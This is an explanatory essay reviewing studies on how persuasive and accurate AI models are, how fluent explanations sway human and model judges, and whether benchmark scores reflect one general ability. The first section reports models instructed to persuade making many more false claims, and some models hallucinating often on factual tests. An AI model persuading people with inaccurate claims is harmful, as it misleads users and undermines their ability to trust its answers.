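Many readers would trust an argument more if it contained specific facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports measurements of both how persuasive such arguments are and how much of them is true. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference from a control group.

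Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. Some called for storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values, and one called for a focus on facts and evidence. The facts prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To test this method, they had two professional fact-checkers score 198 of the messages, and the fact-checkers' average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the method works on claims by other models.

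The facts prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with the facts prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the prompt must have caused the drop. The prompt even called for high-quality facts, according to the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 without it. Perhaps a model that has to supply so many facts runs out of ones it can recall reliably, though the experiments didn't test this.

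Training had similar effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version, and the two apparently differed only in post-training. When the researchers generated at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and had a second model pick the most persuasive, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

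Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then looked at their results.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
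| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Expected inaccurate claims | 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 | 22.5 × 0.300 = 6.75 |
| Expected accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.75 |

On the published figures, a participant in the most persuasive conditions would see about seven and a half times as many false claims as in an average conversation, and more than three times as many accurate ones. Most of the increase in false claims comes from the number of claims, which is four times as high, while the error rate is a little under twice as high. The preprint had slightly lower figures for those conditions, 22.1 claims with 29.7% inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims.

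### Accuracy and persuasion can also rise together

The study gives some support for trusting a well-informed argument. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, even though the models were instructed to persuade rather than inform. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same general conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

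The pattern did not hold among commercial models, whose developers had trained them in different ways. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a much smaller version of Llama 3.1 and a larger share than for GPT-3.5. Not every training method made models more persuasive but less accurate. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate and did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

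How persuasive the model was seemed to depend on the number of claims it made, not on how many were false. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its claims became 2.5 points less accurate, but it was no more persuasive.

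This is only partly reassuring, because participants weren't drawn to falsehood but gave little sign of discounting it. If true and false claims persuade about equally well, being persuaded is poor evidence that a claim is true. However, the study compares prompts, models and training methods rather than single arguments, so it can't show whether the more convincing of two conversations with the same model and prompt is the less accurate one. Its models also argued for a fixed side, so their error rates may not apply to a model answering an ordinary question.

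### Longer explanations and more confident readers

In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 participants questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

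Participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. That is better than chance, so the explanations were of some use, but it is much closer to the invented model's 0.515 than to the person's 0.80. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful didn't reach the reader.

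A second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The shortest responses had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses without any.

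Participants also trusted an answer much less if it began with "I am not sure", whether or not the answer was right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice tests overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

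The participants knew little about the subjects. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had chosen questions across the range of model confidence. Readers with more expertise, or with easier questions, might do better.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a wrong explanation can hurt people's judgment. Eighty crowdworkers decided whether claims were true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. One group saw only the claims, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with an explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

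| Readers' accuracy | Claim only | With passages | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |

The first two groups never saw the explanations, so their results show how hard the claims were without them. Readers given a wrong explanation did worse than readers given no help, and worse than chance. Several of them said the explanation had looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages.

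Since each claim was either true or false, the table also shows that readers accepted 87% of the right explanations and 65% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. With the starting accuracy of 78%, Bayes' rule gives an accepted explanation an 83% chance of being right and a rejected one a 57% chance.

On average, readers did about as well with explanations as with passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But this average depends on how often the model is right. Compared with passages, readers scored 8 points higher with an explanation when it was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences held at other levels of model accuracy, explanations would be better than passages only when the model was right more than 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on such claims. That would make explanations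 more useful on average, but it wouldn't make the remaining errors any easier to spot.

Si and colleagues also showed readers one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. These readers relied less on wrong explanations, but they did no better overall than readers who had the passages.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to judge text that is easy to read as more likely to be true, a habit that works when ease and truth go together. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 81 readers gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer the false text, but the readers did not rate it lower on average.

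### Doctors who had training in AI

Crowdworkers may know too little to notice the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

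Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% for doctors given correct advice and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half the second group's cases came with flawed advice, so if those doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician calls the problem a "fluency trap" and reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

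The trial had no group without AI, so some of the loss may reflect help the doctors didn't get rather than harm from bad advice. The experiment by Si and colleagues could separate these two effects and found both. The researchers in the trial also inserted the errors themselves, in half the cases, so the trial shows how well-written bad advice affects doctors but not how often they would get such advice in a clinic.

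Some of the loss is preventable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped more, but both gave the doctors information about accuracy that they couldn't get from the recommendation's prose.

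### Style and votes for chatbots

Style also affects how people rank models. On sites known as arenas, users see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the one they prefer. Companies quote the resulting rankings as a sign of quality, and preference optimisation trains models on similar comparisons.

Users could vote for a well-presented answer because the presentation distracts them from errors, or because a clear layout is part of a good answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena that the French government supports. It measures formatting, length and language together, since long answers tend to have more lists and bold text. Adjusting for these features changed the ranking of the models, but the study couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of a better answer, because votes don't separately measure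 whether an answer is correct.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a score for accuracy, and its results are more favourable to users. Judged accuracy affected their choices more than any other feature. When one answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy and the other scored 3, users chose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and they almost never chose an answer that scored 0.

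Votes therefore give some information about accuracy, but even when two answers differed by four points out of ten, users chose the more accurate one only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy affected votes mostly at the bottom of the scale, which suggests that users reject very bad answers but are much less sensitive to the difference between a fairly accurate answer and a very accurate one. A fluent answer with a few wrong dates would probably fall in the range where votes are least informative.

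### Asking another model to check

A reader who can't judge an answer might have a second model check it. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested in *ReFACT* whether models can find errors in fluent scientific text. They took highly rated answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit and had a model change one fact in each by reversing a statement or swapping a term. For instance, the model changed "DNA" to "RNA" in an answer about ageing that said cells sometimes copy their DNA incorrectly. Human annotators kept 1,001 altered answers that were coherent, plausible and false.

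GPT-4o, the best of the nine models overall, classified 67% of single answers correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. It did worse when it had to choose between two answers, at 60%. That is surprising, because the second answer gives the model something to compare the first with. But the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 improved from 65% to 71%.

The models often could not identify or correct the error. GPT-4o located 47% of the swapped terms and, when the researchers marked the term for it, supplied the right replacement 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong locations given by the Gemma and Llama models, and 61% were unrelated in meaning to the real error. Many were technical terms or names that stood out in the text. A model can therefore be right that an answer contains an error but object to a part that is true.

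These models are now old, and the newer GPT-5 is far better at recognising false claims, at least when it sees them alone. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), it identified 95.3% of the false claims in the hardest of three sets. When the researchers then showed it fabricated evidence for the same claims, that share fell to 38.8% after the first round of evidence and to 24.6% by the fifth. In the easiest set, it fell from 99.6% to 62.6%. The evidence was designed to deceive, so an ordinary mistaken answer should mislead GPT-5 less. Still, the claims themselves stayed the same, and GPT-5 changed its verdicts because of the evidence added to them.

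Explanations can also make a model less likely to notice unreliable answers, even when nobody means to deceive it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for non-expert readers and had them judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without written explanations. The first of five tasks was to estimate how far off a forecast was. The models were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with an explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations didn't improve accuracy on the other four tasks either. When the researchers fed the forecasting program abnormal data, the explanations appeared to make the models worse at noticing that its forecasts were unreliable.

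## Whether one general ability lies behind scores on different tasks

A single well-argued answer is weak evidence that the answer is true, but a long record of good answers may still help a user judge the model. If models that write better essays are also better at history, arithmetic and code, a good record on one task type is a reason to expect good results on the others. The second premise of the inference is that competence extends across task types in this way. Psychologists have studied whether it does in people for more than a century, and researchers have borrowed their methods to study models.

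### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability, g or general intelligence, contributed to performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

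Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical claim that one number summarises much of the difference between people's scores from the causal claim that a real capacity in the mind produces those scores. Few dispute the statistical claim. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any such capacity. If each test draws on many small mental processes, two tests will correlate because they share some of them. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help each other develop, so they become correlated by adulthood.

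The disagreement matters for predicting scores on a new test. A single capacity that causes all the scores should affect the new test too, but if overlap between the tests causes them, the prediction will work only to the extent that the new test shares processes with the old ones.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose researchers test many models on four tasks and rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and measures how far scores are spread out.) They then correlate every task with every other and get this invented matrix:

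| | Essays | Summaries | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Summaries | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here every task gets a weight of 0.5. The variance of this sum is the total of all the entries in the matrix after each is multiplied by the weights of its two tasks, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every entry. The 16 entries add up to 12, so the variance is 0.25 × 12 = 3. The four tasks have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 75% of it.

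The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.5 for essays and summaries and −0.5 for arithmetic and code, and its variance is 0.6, or 15% of the total. A model scores high on this component if it does better at essays and summaries than its overall level would suggest, and worse at arithmetic and code. The remaining 10% of the variance comes from differences between essays and summaries and between arithmetic and code.

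Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It treats each score as a combination of one or more shared factors and something specific to the task, including chance error, and is used to explain only the shared part. A task's loading on a factor indicates how strongly its scores depend on that factor. To decide how many factors or components to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which discards any no larger than those found in a same-sized table of random numbers.

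Predicting a score from a component that accounts for 75% of the variance still leaves large errors. In the example, knowing a model's position on the first component reduces the typical error to √(1 − 0.75), or half a standard deviation. The tests that Ilić and Gignac used had an average standard deviation of 20 points, so the typical error on such a test would be 10 points. Predictions from a single task are less accurate. Essay and code scores have a correlation of 0.6, so a user who knew only a model's essay score would predict its code score with a typical error of √(1 − 0.36) × 20 = 16 points, compared with 20 for someone who knew nothing about the model.

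### How strongly benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank in maths almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. However, some pairs have only five models in common, so a single model can change their correlation a lot.

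Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a larger and more complete set of scores from Artificial Analysis, covering 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variance in the scores of 83 models across six creative domains.

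These results show fairly clearly that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, and that this tendency is stronger than it is in people. They don't answer two other questions that people confuse with this one: how accurate a particular model will be on a new task, and why the scores rise together.

### Why an early study found three factors

The first attempts to find a general factor in models reached different conclusions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that models' abilities were "not monolithic", while Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor.

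| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 | 591 |
| Tasks | 27 | 12 |
| Average correlation between tasks | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Main factors (share of variance) | Comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%), reasoning (17%) | General ability (66%) |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Burnell and colleagues included tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and their sample mixed base models with models trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is enough to produce a separate factor for text prediction. Ilić and Gignac did not test text prediction. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Tests this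 similar would produce a strong general factor even if models differed widely on other kinds of work.

The methods differed too. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could lie behind them. With only 29 models for 27 tasks, their analysis also fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac first tried a structure with four narrower abilities taken from research on people, but it gave no usable solution. A single factor didn't fit well either, so they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The two studies' results are more similar than their main conclusions suggest, since both found mostly positive correlations and neither found that a single factor was enough to explain the scores.

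In the earlier study, WikiFact, a test of factual recall, loaded mainly on the comprehension factor, as did summarising news articles. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues had labelled both as tests of knowledge before the analysis. Success on different kinds of factual question may therefore depend on different abilities, but the evidence is weak because the study covered so few models, all of them now old.

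Ilić and Gignac also asked why the factor was stronger in models than in people. Part of the reason is that model tests can be very long, which removes much of the chance error that weakens correlations in people. On their six shortest tests, with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. Their range of tests was also narrow, with no spatial tests, which are standard in human intelligence testing. But people's scores on the verbal parts of a well-known intelligence test have an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range probably isn't the whole explanation.

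### One scale for every model

If scores rise together this strongly, a single number might summarise a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to provide one. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that:

score of m on b = σ(α × (C − D))

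The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope α is 2, a model scores 73% when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is half a unit below. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks.

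Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model, and that they chose one for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation. It also predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The number, which combines results from many tasks, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%.

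Some of the errors vary by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general index despite being very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general index of 160.

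### One deep ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that remain after the general component. Its principal component analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and it estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component has positive weights on all the leading benchmarks and accounts for about half the variance. This share is smaller than in the analysis of 156 models, perhaps because the benchmarks here are more varied and include video and computer use as well as maths and code.

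The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of agents, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest maths. The five highest scores on it all belong to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models. Claude models therefore tend to be better at the first group of tasks and worse at the second than other models at the same general level. This doesn't mean they are worse overall, because the second component is uncorrelated with the first.

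Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all together because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. AlphaGo resembles the contingent world, since it played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models resemble the deep world, since they learned only to predict web text and began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

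The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write software, and its models became unusually good at writing software but not at advanced maths. If one ability produced both skills, they should have improved together. Epoch AI considers the evidence weak because the component is small and some ability may still have carried over.

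The two explanations have different implications for tasks that nobody measures. If the deep one is right, a model with a high general score should also do well on an obscure task. If the contingent one is right, a user can expect this only with further reason to think that the developer worked on that task or a similar one. Supplying correct references for little-known papers could easily be a task on which few developers have tried to improve their models.

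Epoch AI suggests deciding between them by testing models on unusual tasks they couldn't have seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general component. It notes that outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual, because they don't know what developers have trained on. Benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models fail them, which would bias the sample toward exceptions. Developers could run a more direct test by training a model further on a single field and measuring how its performance changes in other fields.

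Haznitrama and colleagues came close to the first kind of test. They adapted three tests that psychologists give to people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation. But the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark average. The models also did better with text than with images on all three tests, so part of the result may reflect how well they read images. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models.

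*AGC-Bench* reports a creativity factor that remained when the analysis controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge. Creative tasks therefore seem to have something in common besides reasoning, which is hard to explain if a single reasoning ability lies behind all performance.

### Models from different years

A high correlation can also arise because the models in a sample differ greatly in age. Suppose three models from 2023 score 10, 12 and 14 on coding and 14, 12 and 10 on history. Three models from 2026 score 80, 82 and 84 on coding and 84, 82 and 80 on history. Within each year, the model with the highest coding score has the lowest history score. But across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.54 and the ordinary correlation is above 0.99, because every 2026 model outscores every 2023 model on both tasks. A user who relied on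 either correlation to choose among the 2026 models would wrongly expect the best one at coding to be good at history relative to the others.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any task. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

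Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then recorded how far each model was above or below the line. A model above the line on one benchmark was usually above it on the others too. With this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor in this sample, but not most of it.

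This correction doesn't account for differences in model size. Developers often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one usually scores higher on every benchmark. Such pairs keep the correlations high even when all the models are equally new.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those from September 2024 onward. The last figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. The share could also have fallen because recent models are closer together in general ability, since their particular strengths and chance error would then account for more of the differences between them.

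### What one task adds once general ability is known

A user who already knows a model's general level may want to know whether its success on one task says anything more about another. Partial correlation answers this. If A and B are two tasks and G is general ability:

r(A, B given G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) ÷ √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

The product r_AG × r_BG is the correlation that A and B would have if general ability were their only connection. Subtracting it leaves the part that general ability doesn't explain, and the denominator rescales that part.

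Suppose scores on essays and code correlate at 0.66, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. The partial correlation is (0.66 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.06, so among models with the same general ability, the better essay writer is hardly more likely to be the better programmer. If scores on essays and summaries correlated at 0.78, and each still correlated at 0.8 with general ability, the partial correlation would be higher, at 0.39.

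Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) gave 13 tasks to 45 models that can read images of documents. The tasks included copying out text, translating, summarising and answering questions about tables. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 when they controlled each pair for the model's average on the remaining tasks. With this control, the average correlation was 0.38 for tasks in the same family, such as the two kinds of summarising, and 0.07 for tasks in different families. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

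Gabburo and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure separate skills and that "capabilities do not come together". The fall in correlation from 0.66 to 0.09 doesn't support the second claim, because a single general ability would produce almost the same fall. If one ability were the only connection between tasks, and all 78 pairs had a correlation of exactly 0.66, controlling for the average of the other 11 tasks would leave 0.08. The result does support the narrower claim that one task predicts a task from another family almost entirely through the model's general level. The correlation that remains within families is better evidence for separate skills.

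A specialised model's score on one task can be a very poor guide to its score on another. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model built to copy text from documents, had the second-highest score on that task, at 81.8 out of 100, but scored 19.7 on picking out names and other entities. Another specialist, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 on copying text and 0.3 on entities, because it answered every request in its own fixed format. General-purpose models show less extreme differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model tested separately for comparison, came first in translation and twenty-seventh in converting pages to formatted text.

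Krakauer also removed the general component from his five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that the general factor hides specialisation. But the negative average comes mostly from the arithmetic of removing the component. When that component weights all the tasks about equally, what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero, so a model above its general level on one task must be below it on another. With five tasks, this produces an average correlation of around −0.25 whether or not models specialise. Gabburo and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the two tasks they were comparing out of the average score.

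The individual correlations are more informative than that average. In Krakauer's data, competition maths and graduate-level science questions still had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming problems still had one of 0.53. The correlation between school arithmetic and graduate science was −0.80. The two maths tests therefore fell into different groups, so a benchmark's subject may be a poor guide to which other results it predicts. However, the sample of 19 models is small, and the link between competition maths and graduate science was much weaker in models from mid-2024 than in those from the year before.

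### What the general factor measures

The meaning of a general factor in benchmark scores depends on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A maths benchmark might, for example, partly measure whether a model saw the questions in training. In the document tasks, a Qwen model had written most of the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher overall than others of the same size. Their advantage averaged 8.7 points on tasks that compared an answer's wording with a reference, but 2.7 points on two tasks that didn't. Some of what looks like general ability on these tasks may therefore be similarity in style to the model that wrote the answers.

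In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns (2025) raises the same doubt about the general factor. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. Larger models scored higher on it, and Kearns argues that it mainly reflects model size (the number of adjustable values in the network) rather than an ability.

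He then built an alternative in which size influences several abilities and each ability is related to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a smaller one with 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. But in his own comparison, a version with the S-shaped curve and without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, while adding size made little difference. The number of abilities a researcher finds can thus depend on the assumed shape of the relationship between ability and scores.

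Size also can't be the whole explanation. It accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and controlling for it lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as the average in people. Kearns also predicted scores on each task from scores on the others, using the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the top 20%. His statistical model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but size alone did worse than both on all 19 tasks, so a model's scores on other tasks carry information that its size doesn't.

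Another limit is that Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Kearns all used the percentage of questions that models answered correctly. A factor drawn from such scores measures accuracy, so a model can score high on it and still hallucinate often.

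## Whether a more able model is more reliable about facts

The third premise is that competence makes a model reliable. On factual questions, reliability depends on how many answers a model knows and on what it does when it doesn't know one. A model that knows more has fewer occasions to make something up, but it may still make up an answer whenever it doesn't know one. An accuracy score can't show this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" are scored the same.

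### Right answers minus wrong ones

AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is which type of error JavaScript gives when a program applies the delete operator to "super.prop". A GPT-5 agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer without tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

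Jackson and colleagues published results for 36 models in November 2025. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. The Omniscience Index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, follows from these figures:

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
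|---|---|---|
| Right | 39% | 16% |
| Not fully right | 61% | 84% |
| Wrong | 0.81 × 61 = 49.4% | 0.26 × 84 = 21.8% |
| Index | 39 − 49.4 = −10.4 | 16 − 21.8 = −5.8 |

The less accurate model, Haiku, therefore scored higher than GPT-5, but its answers were no more likely to be right. Excluding partly correct answers, 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku scored higher because it answered far fewer questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

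The order also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead of a whole one. GPT-5 would then score 14.3 and Haiku 5.1. Haiku ranks higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.83 times the credit for a right one, so a user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

General ability predicted the index poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' combined measure of ability but hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B had a better index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model with stronger general results. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

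The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index overall, at 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

### The standings in December 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Net score is the new name for the index. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers:

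- wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions
- answers that were not fully right: 100 − 79 = 21% of all questions
- hallucination rate: 12 ÷ 21 = 57%

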